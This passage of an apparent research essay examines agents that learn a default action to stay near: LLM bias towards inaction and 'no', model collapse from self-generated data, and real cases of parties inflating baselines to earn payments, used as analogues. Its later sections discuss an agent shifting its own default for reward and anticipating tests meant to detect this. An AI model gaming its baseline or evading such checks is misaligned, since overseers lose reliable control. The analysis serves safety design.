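$$\mathrm{KL} = \log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

If the agent's action averages one unit away from the default's, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the divergence is about 3.1 nats when the default's standard deviation is 0.5 and about 5,000 nats when it is 0.01. In the second case, the penalty pulls the agent strongly towards an action that nobody demonstrated in that situation. Rudner and colleagues prove that the corrections applied to the agent during training grow without limit as the default's variance shrinks, and they found that learning became slow and unstable.

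Setting a minimum variance keeps the numbers manageable, but the default still pulls the agent towards a poor average. Rudner and colleagues instead made the default a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Their agents did much better than leading methods on a range of simulated walking and hand tasks.

In unfamiliar situations, the Bayesian imitator of Cohen, Bengio and colleagues is too permissive, whereas the network that Rudner and colleagues studied is too strict and holds the agent to the wrong action. A designer who knows only that an agent stays close to its default can't tell which of these problems the default has. Rudner and colleagues worked with continuous movements, so their result may not carry over to language models, which assign probabilities to words.

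### Language models that hold back

A chatbot could pick up a bias towards doing nothing from the human writing it first learned to predict, or from later training on what people consider good answers.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four studies comparing models with people. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the first study gave 13 moral dilemmas, including whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine cooperation problems to 285 people from a representative US sample and to four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. The models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

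The models also tended to answer "no" even when a rewording had swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". According to 404 Media, a technology news site, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the two wordings, and the four models' answers differed by between 9.8 and 33.7 points. The models showed both biases again in the second study, which reworded the dilemmas for 474 new participants, and in the third, which used everyday disputes from a Reddit forum.

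People often confuse inaction with the status quo. *CogBias* (2026) describes *omission bias* as judging harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act, and *status quo bias* as favouring the current state over alternatives. Psychologists separated the two experimentally in the 1990s. In a program that waters a field every morning, omission bias would favour leaving the valves shut, while status quo bias would favour opening them as usual. An agent whose default is to act routinely could therefore have either bias without the other.

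#### Newer models

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a replication. It presents each dilemma in two versions with the same two outcomes. In one, you owe a relative money and haven't started to repay it, and the question is whether you will start. In the other, you have scheduled the transfer for tomorrow, and the question is whether you will cancel it. Answering "no" to both means not paying in the first version and paying in the second, so the two answers have only inaction in common.

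The share of the 218 dilemmas in which a model chose inaction in both versions ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family, and in Llama 3.1 the share fell from 49% with 8 billion parameters to 11% with 70 billion. But Gemini 2.0 Flash chose to *act* in both versions of 23% of the dilemmas, far more than any other model.

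These figures overstate how often the bias would appear in ordinary use, because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which simulated philosophers of different schools took opposite sides. The average was about 30% on these dilemmas and 12% on a sample of those they left out. They didn't test people, so we can't tell from their results whether the models are more biased than humans.

The answer format is also a problem. Inaction is always the "no" answer in this test, so a model that merely tends to print "no" gets the same score as one that avoids acting. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models lean towards "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. When he replaced neutral A and B options with "yes" and "no" in English questions, the number of answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Oh and Demberg (2025),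 in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' moral judgements, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views don't hold up.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these influences in ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million answers. The basic step compares two forms of a question that differ in one respect. If a model backs a course of action 90% of the time when that means answering "yes", and 30% of the time when it means answering "no", its stance is 0.9 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.2, slightly in favour. Its bias toward "yes" is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, out of a maximum of 1.

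Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of 0.70 towards "no" and 0.21 towards whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without extra reasoning, was hardly affected by the words "yes" and "no" themselves, but had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. It tended to endorse whatever the question proposed, even when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with other labels. Every model had at least one measurable pull in every reasoning setting, though those in Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning were all small.

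Huang doesn't estimate a bias towards inaction, so the 2025 finding remains untested on most of these models. The measured biases were strongest on dilemmas where a model had no clear stance and disappeared when it had one. This is a problem for a learned default, since an agent uses its default mainly in unclear cases.

A designer who learns a default from a model's answers can avoid much of this by letting the model state its decision in its own words instead of asking for a yes or a no. When models answered this way and another model classified their answers, two families of judging models agreed on 99.3% of the answers. The results also matched the models' stances as measured by separate ratings.

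#### Human text or later training

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the bias. The version tuned as a chatbot showed strong biases towards inaction and towards "no". The pretrained version, which had only learned to predict text, showed neither bias, and neither did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to align the model with what a company and its users consider good chatbot behaviour.

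This evidence comes from one family of models, and a pretrained model that answered almost at random would also show no consistent bias. Centaur is better evidence against human choices as the source of the bias, because it was trained on records of such choices and still lacked the bias. Lee and colleagues didn't compare stages of training, so their benchmark doesn't show where the bias comes from.

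If the explanation is right, the designer can avoid the bias towards inaction by measuring the KL penalty from the pretrained model instead of a finished chatbot. The bias may come from the training that developers gave the chatbot to make it behave well, which is also why the chatbot may seem the safer starting point.

### Learning from its own record

An agent that learns its default from its own behaviour has fewer human habits to copy over time, which raises the question of what replaces them.

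Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied a chain of learners in which each learns a language from the one before. Every learner has the same *prior*, the probabilities it gives to the possible languages before hearing anything. It updates them by Bayes' rule, picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities (the *posterior*), and speaks it to the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, as the chain grows, the probability that a learner speaks a given language converges to that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner spoke, as long as any language can eventually lead to any other.

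If a speaker's language is drawn from the prior, and a listener hears the speaker and draws a new language from the resulting posterior, then by Bayes' rule the new language also follows the prior. The prior is therefore the only distribution that stays the same from one generation to the next.

Suppose that the farmer waters heavily on 80% of dry mornings. The program considers two descriptions of her habit, "heavy" (80% of dry mornings), with a prior probability of 0.3, and "light" (20%), with a prior of 0.7. It starts with "heavy", which is correct. Every winter it discards its old records, looks at a few dry mornings from its own last season, and picks a description from the posterior. If it looks at only one morning, the posterior probability of "heavy" is 0.24/0.38, or 63%, after heavy watering and 0.06/0.62, or 10%, after light watering. The chance that the program still uses "heavy"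 a year later is then 0.8 × 63% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 52%.

| Winters passed | Chance of "heavy", learning from one morning a season | Chance of "heavy", learning from five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 52% | 86% |
| 2 | 37% | 74% |
| 5 | 30% | 52% |
| 20 | 30% | 31% |

Collecting more records per season slows the change but doesn't alter the end result. After twenty winters, the default reflects the designer's starting assumptions and almost nothing about the farmer.

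The result depends on each learner picking a description at random from its posterior. A learner that always takes the most probable description can exaggerate the prior. If "heavy" had a prior probability of 0.15 and the program had data from one morning a season, "light" would be more probable whatever the data, so the program would switch to "light" in the first winter and never return. A program that picked at random from its posterior would use "heavy" 15% of the time in the long run.

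#### Losing rare actions

A program that estimates its default by counting, as Simão and colleagues do, has no prior in familiar situations for the chain to return to, so its estimates drift and rare actions tend to disappear. Suppose the farmer checked the pump on 2 of 100 dry mornings. If the program follows that rate for 100 mornings, the chance that it never checks the pump is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. A new estimate from those mornings would then give checking the pump a probability of zero, and the program would never do it again. If the program keeps re-estimating its default from its own actions, it eventually repeats a single action.

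Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found a similar loss in language models. They trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on text from Wikipedia, used it to generate replacement text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Over the generations, the models got worse at predicting real text. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

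The published reply is that generated data should be added to the original data instead of replacing it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, showed that error then stays bounded, in several kinds of trained model and in a proof for linear regression. The arithmetic is easiest for a simple average. Let *v* be the variance of an estimate from the original records, and let every generation produce as many new records as there were originals. If new records replace old ones, each generation adds another *v*, so after 100 generations the variance is 100*v*. If all records stay, the *i*-th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the total, so its noise adds only *v*/*i*²:

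$$v\Big(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \cdots\Big) = \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v \approx 1.64\,v .$$

The typical error therefore grows tenfold over 100 generations in one case and by at most 28% in the other. Shumailov and colleagues had already found that mixing a tenth of the original data back in at each generation led to only minor degradation.

This reply applies to random error, but an agent that pursues a score also moves its default in one direction. Suppose the farmer's records put heavy watering at 30%, and a reward leads the program to water heavily 5 percentage points more often than its default each year. If each season's records replace the last, the default reaches 80% after ten seasons. If the program keeps all the records, the default reaches about 40% and continues to rise slowly, because the farmer's records become a smaller share of the total. If the designer always gives the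 farmer's records half the weight, the default never passes 35%. The designer of such an agent therefore has to keep the original data and also fix how much weight it gets.

### Agents that repeat what they stored

Some agents built on language models store past attempts and look them up when a similar task arrives, which gives them a learned default without retraining. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong et al., 2025) found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to closely resemble the stored output too. If the stored output contains a mistake, the agent may repeat it and store the repetition, making its later work worse. Some attempts that looked correct were also misleading as examples. The paper proposes selecting carefully which attempts the agent stores and which it deletes.

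Repetition changes the pattern of errors even when it doesn't raise their number. Suppose the email assistant handles 50 recurring kinds of request and gets 10% of its replies wrong when it works each one out afresh, with the mistakes spread over all 50 kinds. If it instead stores its first reply to each kind and always repeats it, it will be wrong every time on about five kinds and never on the others. The error rate is still about 10%, but the records for those five kinds now contain the same wrong reply every time, so a default learned from them gives that reply a probability of 1.

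A stored action can also go out of date. In *SkillShift-Bench*, Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) tested agents that save procedures for using websites and reuse them later. They wrote 355 tasks on three systems for software projects, online shops and web publishing. They then changed the sites by using new versions or themes, altering page layouts, and adding pop-ups that blocked the next step. Every task was still possible. After the changes, the agents succeeded less often, took more steps and had more failures when they called a saved procedure, and pop-ups hurt performance the most.

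The saved procedures were often still right for the task, but the next step no longer worked on the current page. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the library unchanged and had the agent check which candidate actions the page allowed, which improved results. They also analyse an idealised agent that uses its saved skills as a base distribution and adjusts its behaviour in response to recent results, with a KL penalty for departing from that base. Over *K* tasks, its total shortfall from the best such policy grows roughly as *K*^(2/3), provided the amount of change in the sites stays bounded. A thousand times as many tasks would then cut the average shortfall about tenfold. The proof requires the base distribution to give every action some probability. A default learned by counting the agent's own past actions fails that condition once an action no longer appears in its records.

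### Which biases show up as disagreement

A cautious agent can use models of the demonstrator to determine its default action and models of the world to decide whether to depart from it. A bias is easiest to detect when it makes the models of the demonstrator disagree, because the agent can then ask her.

Causal confusion can show up as disagreement between models of the driver. In one model, the driver might brake when there is an obstacle, and in another, when the dashboard light is on. Both fit the records equally well, but they predict different actions when there is an obstacle ahead and the light is off, so a conservative imitator that kept both would ask for help. Inertia should be even easier to handle. Suppose one model has the driver pull away with 90% probability when the light turns green, while an inertia model gives a stationary car a 1 in 300 chance of moving at any reading.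 A single 30-second wait raises the odds of the green-light model over the inertia model about 730-fold. With α set to 0.001 and equal starting weights, the imitator would drop the inertia model after two red lights.

The records held enough evidence, but trained cars still got stuck, so the learning method failed to use that evidence. A single neural network doesn't keep track of competing explanations, and a cue that predicts correctly 99.7% of the time dominates its training.

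Several separately trained networks come closer to such a list. In an experiment that Cohen and colleagues cite, an imitator that deferred to the demonstrator when its networks disagreed was more robust. Separate networks can also expose the variance collapse, because the agent asks the demonstrator when two networks are each nearly certain of a different action. It doesn't ask if both have settled on the same wrong action, which is more likely when they share a design.

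If the farmer overwaters every year, every model of her behavior that fits her records predicts overwatering. The program would use less water only if all its models of the world predicted that this would be better. Because she never tried less water, some of them will probably predict a poor harvest, and the program will go on overwatering.

Biases from a shared stage of training are harder to notice because they affect every model in the same way. If the designer builds all the agent's models from one chatbot, they may all lean towards inaction, which makes an already cautious agent more cautious under the unanimity rule. A shared bias towards approving whatever a question proposes, like the one Huang measured in GPT-5.6-Luna, would be more dangerous. If asked whether to leave the default, all the models might answer yes because of that bias rather than the merits, and the agent would count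 this as unanimous agreement.

A designer can detect biases like these by giving a model two equivalent versions of each choice in separate conversations and checking whether its answers agree. Asking the model to compare the versions itself may not work. When Lee and colleagues told models to imagine the reversed version of a dilemma before answering, the models on average chose inaction in both versions more often. Asking them to state a moral principle first made this less common, although some of the models' answers shifted to action in both versions instead.

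The designer couldn't expose the email assistant's five wrong replies or the forgotten pump by rewording her question. The records no longer contain the right reply or the pump check, so every model fitted to them would give the same answer. To find what is missing, she would need records that the agent didn't produce.

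## Field evidence from places where past behaviour sets the baseline

An agent's records can be misleading by accident, as when a program fails to check a pump. A party may also produce misleading records on purpose when those records determine what it earns. Two payment schemes provide evidence of this. One paid electricity customers to be ready to use less power than they otherwise would have, and the other paid chemical factories to destroy a waste gas that they would otherwise have released. In both, an administrator used each party's own behaviour to estimate what it would have done without the payment.

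These cases show what people did when they could read the rule and gain from moving their own baseline. They can't show how well a default restrains anyone, because the baselines in these schemes determined a payment, whereas an agent's default determines an action.

### Stadium lights on a day without a game

PJM, which runs the electricity grid in Maryland and several other US states, used to pay customers for promising to cut their use in an emergency. Companies signed up the customers, promised PJM a total cut in megawatts (MW) for each area, and shared the annual payment with the customers. One of these companies, Enerwise, signed up the Maryland Stadium Authority, which owns the Camden Yards baseball park in Baltimore. The facts come from *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), which approved a settlement between Enerwise and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission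 (FERC).

PJM offered several ways to calculate a cut and told companies to choose the most accurate. The one Enerwise mostly used in 2009 compared a customer's metered use before and during the event:

$$\text{credited cut} = L_{\text{two hours before}} - L_{\text{during}}$$

Suppose that a stadium normally draws 6 MW and can get down to 3 MW in an emergency. Its true cut is 3 MW. If it turns on an extra 2 MW of lighting beforehand and turns it off just before the event, the meter shows a fall from 8 to 3, and the stadium gets credit for 5 MW. The grid is no better off. (These numbers are invented.)

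In January 2009, Enerwise recommended raising the stadium's promised cut from 2.77 to 4.6 MW. The increase relied on running two generators at once, which Enerwise knew could make them shut down. That spring, PJM introduced a test for areas where no emergency had occurred by mid-August. A company that missed its promised total in the test would pay a penalty of 120% of the revenue tied to the shortfall. One customer's extra cut could make up for another's shortfall in the same area, so Enerwise could benefit if the stadium cut more than its own target.

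According to stadium staff, Enerwise told them at a meeting in May 2009 to "turn on everything that [MSA] could" before events. On the day of the August test, the staff turned on the stadium lights, air handlers and other equipment, then turned them off 15 minutes before the test started. They did much the same before three real emergencies in 2010. On 24 September, just after PJM gave two hours' notice of an emergency, people in Baltimore noticed the lights on at Camden Yards, although the home team wasn't playing that day.

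Neither party gained anything from the inflated baseline. In the 2009 test, Enerwise would have exceeded its promised total even without the lights and generators. In 2010, PJM spotted the odd readings before settling the payments and refused to use the two-hour method. The stadium still met its target, by then 4.3 MW, under another method.

Enerwise agreed to pay a $780,000 penalty, spend $500,000 on metering and control equipment, and return $20,726 in profits plus interest. Those profits came from the 1.8 MW that the second generator couldn't reliably provide, so they don't measure what a false baseline is worth. Enerwise accepted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules. PJM later ended the scheme, though FERC doesn't say this case was the reason.

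There was an incentive to inflate the baseline, even though doing so produced no gain. In the weeks before the test, people at both organisations worried that the stadium would miss its target, and an inflated baseline was an easy way to guard against that. It is less clear who was acting on the incentive. The stadium staff testified that they thought they were following a protocol for showing PJM their "load profile". Enerwise's instruction explains their behaviour, whether or not they understood how PJM would use the readings.

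The case also qualifies the earlier point about resets, because a short-lived baseline gives little protection if a party knows when it will be measured and has enough at stake. The email assistant had no reason to shift a default that lasted only three days, since it lost more from the delay than it gained. The stadium's baseline lasted for a single event, but shifting it took only a couple of hours of electricity, and the measurement period began around the time customers learned that an emergency was coming.

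A similar baseline led to a second case, in New England. The grid operator there paid customers for cutting their electricity use below a baseline set for each site, and the firm CES helped a large paper mill in Rumford, Maine, take part. FERC (2013) held CES and Richard Silkman each liable under the anti-manipulation rule it had applied to Enerwise.

### Factories paid to destroy their own waste gas

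The carbon-credit case involved far more money and left better data. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, as a by-product. Under the UN's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a factory in a developing country could earn credits for destroying HFC-23 and sell them to polluters in richer countries, who could then emit more. Each credit represented one tonne of carbon dioxide, and the rules counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

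The administrators realised early on that a factory might make extra waste in order to be paid for destroying it. They therefore set two caps based on each factory's history, which the CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* describes. Leaving out small deductions, a factory earned

$$\text{credits} \approx 11{,}700 \times \min(Q,\,Q_{\text{cap}}) \times \min(w,\,w_{\text{cap}})$$

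Here *Q* is the year's output of HCFC-22 in tonnes and *w* is the waste rate, meaning tonnes of HFC-23 per tonne of HCFC-22. The cap on output was the factory's highest annual output between 2000 and 2004. The cap on the waste rate was the factory's lowest annual rate in those years or 3%, whichever was lower.

A factory couldn't alter its 2000–2004 records afterwards. Below the caps, however, the rule assumed that the factory would have released whatever waste it currently made. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and has a waste-rate cap of 3%. It earns 3.51 million credits a year at a waste rate of 3% and 2.34 million at 2%. At $7 a credit, the price the panel used in 2011, the factory would lose about $8.2 million a year by running the cleaner process.

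#### What the factories did

Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request to change the rule, analysed monitoring reports from 19 projects. Before the scheme, waste rates varied a lot between factories and from year to year. Once credits were available, eleven factories held their rates steady at or slightly above their caps. Another factory's rate was below its cap in its first report and above it in every later one, possibly because its operators had worked out how the rule paid them.

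Output followed the caps too. One factory made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its annual cap, cut back or shut down, and started again on the first day of the next crediting year. This example comes from Carbon Market Watch, a campaigning organisation, but the UN panel found the same pattern, with twelve factories stopping production when they reached the cap.

The best evidence comes from two factories that used up their annual allowance early. While they could earn no more credits, their waste rates fell well below their caps. The Changshu Haike factory in China, whose lowest historical rate was 1.64%, averaged 1.1% over five months without credits, from December 2008 to April 2009. At that rate, it would have earned about a third fewer credits in a normal month. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, also reports that factories produced significantly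 less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits, and that the scheme's rules appeared to be the main influence on total HCFC-22 output.

This comparison distinguishes drift from an incentive. An agent that is only drifting would behave the same way if its records were about to be discarded, but these factories behaved differently when their waste stopped counting. The waste rate also depends on how hard a factory is running, which could have explained the change, but the panel noted that Changshu Haike's output in those months was within its usual range. Other causes, such as the age of the catalyst, are harder to rule out with only two factories. Nobody produced an operator's instructions like the ones in the stadium case, so intent is inferred from the pattern.

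Some factories didn't use the opportunity. Two made less HCFC-22 than they could have earned credits for, and three let their waste rates vary, sometimes below the cap. Carbon Market Watch suggests that these operators either hadn't noticed the incentive or didn't want to act on it.

A sister scheme in Russia used different calculation methods. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, examined how the chance to earn extra credits may have affected waste gas there. They found that waste gas increased dramatically between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. This is weaker evidence than that from the months without credits, because other things also changed in those five years.

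#### How much harm it did

Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, accept that the rules gave factories bad incentives but argue that the total effect on emissions was small. They studied twelve projects in China and Mexico between 2006 and 2013, and found that credits that matched no real reduction and reductions that earned no credit probably came close to cancelling out.

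This is possible because a factory that ran above its caps still destroyed the additional HFC-23 but earned no credits for it. The rules also undervalued the gas. They credited a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while a later estimate puts it at 14,800, about a quarter more. The result depends on Munnings and colleagues' estimates of what each factory would have emitted without the scheme, which nobody can observe.

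If they are right, a low enough baseline can make up for manipulation on average, though each factory still has an incentive to manipulate. But the factories also treated the caps as targets. An agent that gained by shifting its default would probably treat the earlier proposal's monthly limit on shifts the same way, using the whole allowance every month.

#### Changing the rule

The CDM's board suspended the crediting method in late 2010 and adopted a stricter version in November 2011 (CDM Executive Board, *CDM EB 65 Press Highlights*, 2011). An earlier draft proposed capping the waste rate at either 1% or 1.4% and basing the output limit on a factory's average past output instead of its maximum (CDM Watch, 2011). The panel eventually recommended 1%, while Carbon Market Watch had asked for 0.2%.

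The table shows why the level mattered. It gives the credits earned per tonne of HCFC-22, and their value at $7 each:

| Waste rate that earns credits | Credits per tonne of HCFC-22 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (highest under the old rule) | 351 | $2,457 |
| 1% (new rule) | 117 | $819 |
| 0.2% (Carbon Market Watch's proposal) | 23 | $164 |

In 2008 the refrigerant HCFC-22 sold in China for a record low of 8,000 yuan a tonne, or roughly $1,150. At the old maximum, the credits for destroying the waste were worth about twice as much as the product. At 1% they would still add about 70% to its price. The new cap mostly removed the reason to run a process that made extra waste, since factories rarely got their waste rates as low as 1%, but it left a reason to make more HCFC-22. The campaign group EIA objected in *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue* (2011) that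 the new method cut credits by two thirds without removing the incentive to overproduce.

The revision also created a new opportunity for manipulation. Many sites had newer production lines that couldn't earn credits, and the board wanted their waste destroyed too. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Approaches for AM0001* proposed raising a factory's rate from 1.0% to 1.2% if it voluntarily destroyed enough HFC-23 from those lines to at least match the extra credits.

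The panel worked through an example in which a factory makes 30,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 on its older lines and 2,000 on a newer one. The higher rate would bring 702,000 extra credits, but at a waste rate of 2% the newer line produces HFC-23 equivalent to only 468,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The factory could qualify by making the newer line dirtier. (The panel says that a rate of 2.5% would be enough, but the calculation requires 3%.)

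To prevent this, the CDM Executive Board's *Draft revision to the approved baseline and monitoring methodology AM0001* requires the newer lines to have started before 2011 and to produce at least a fifth of the site's output. Each correction to the baseline needed another rule about which past behaviour counted.

The European Union, whose companies bought many of the credits, went further. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) banned the credits from the EU's emissions trading scheme from 1 January 2013, apart from a short transition period for older credits. One reason for the ban was that the returns encouraged factories to produce as much HCFC-22 as the rules allowed.

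#### When the administrator knows the true baseline

Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's article, argues that a more accurate baseline wouldn't have solved the problem. Suppose a company's best alternative business would emit 1 unit of greenhouse gas. A refrigerant factory would emit 100 units, or 2 if it destroyed its waste, and would be worth running only with credits. The board knows all this and would prefer the company not to run the factory. But once the factory is running, the board must choose between emissions of 100 without credits and 2 with them, so it issues the credits. The company expects this and runs the factory. Emissions at the site rise from 1 to 2, and the buyers of the 98 credits can emit another 98 elsewhere.

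In Calel's model, repeating the game doesn't help, because a company that always goes ahead gets its best result every time. He proposes either making the board's threat to withhold credits believable or paying for the destruction directly through an international fund.

The later history supports only part of this. The board did cut the credits a few months after Calel wrote, but it kept paying, as his model predicts. The EU could refuse the credits completely because it was a buyer and didn't have to decide what happened at any particular factory. The designer of an agent that learns its default could end up in the board's position. She might notice that the agent has shifted its default and still prefer it to having no agent, and the risk of being noticed would do little to deter an agent that expected this.

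The months without credits suggest a test she could run before it came to that. She could tell the agent that its records from certain periods won't affect its later default, then compare its behaviour in those periods with its behaviour at other times. But the factories' history also shows how such a test might stop working. Carbon Market Watch used Changshu Haike's 1.1% as evidence that the cap should be no higher than 1% for all factories. A factory that had foreseen this would have had a reason to keep its waste rate high even in months when it earned no credits for it.
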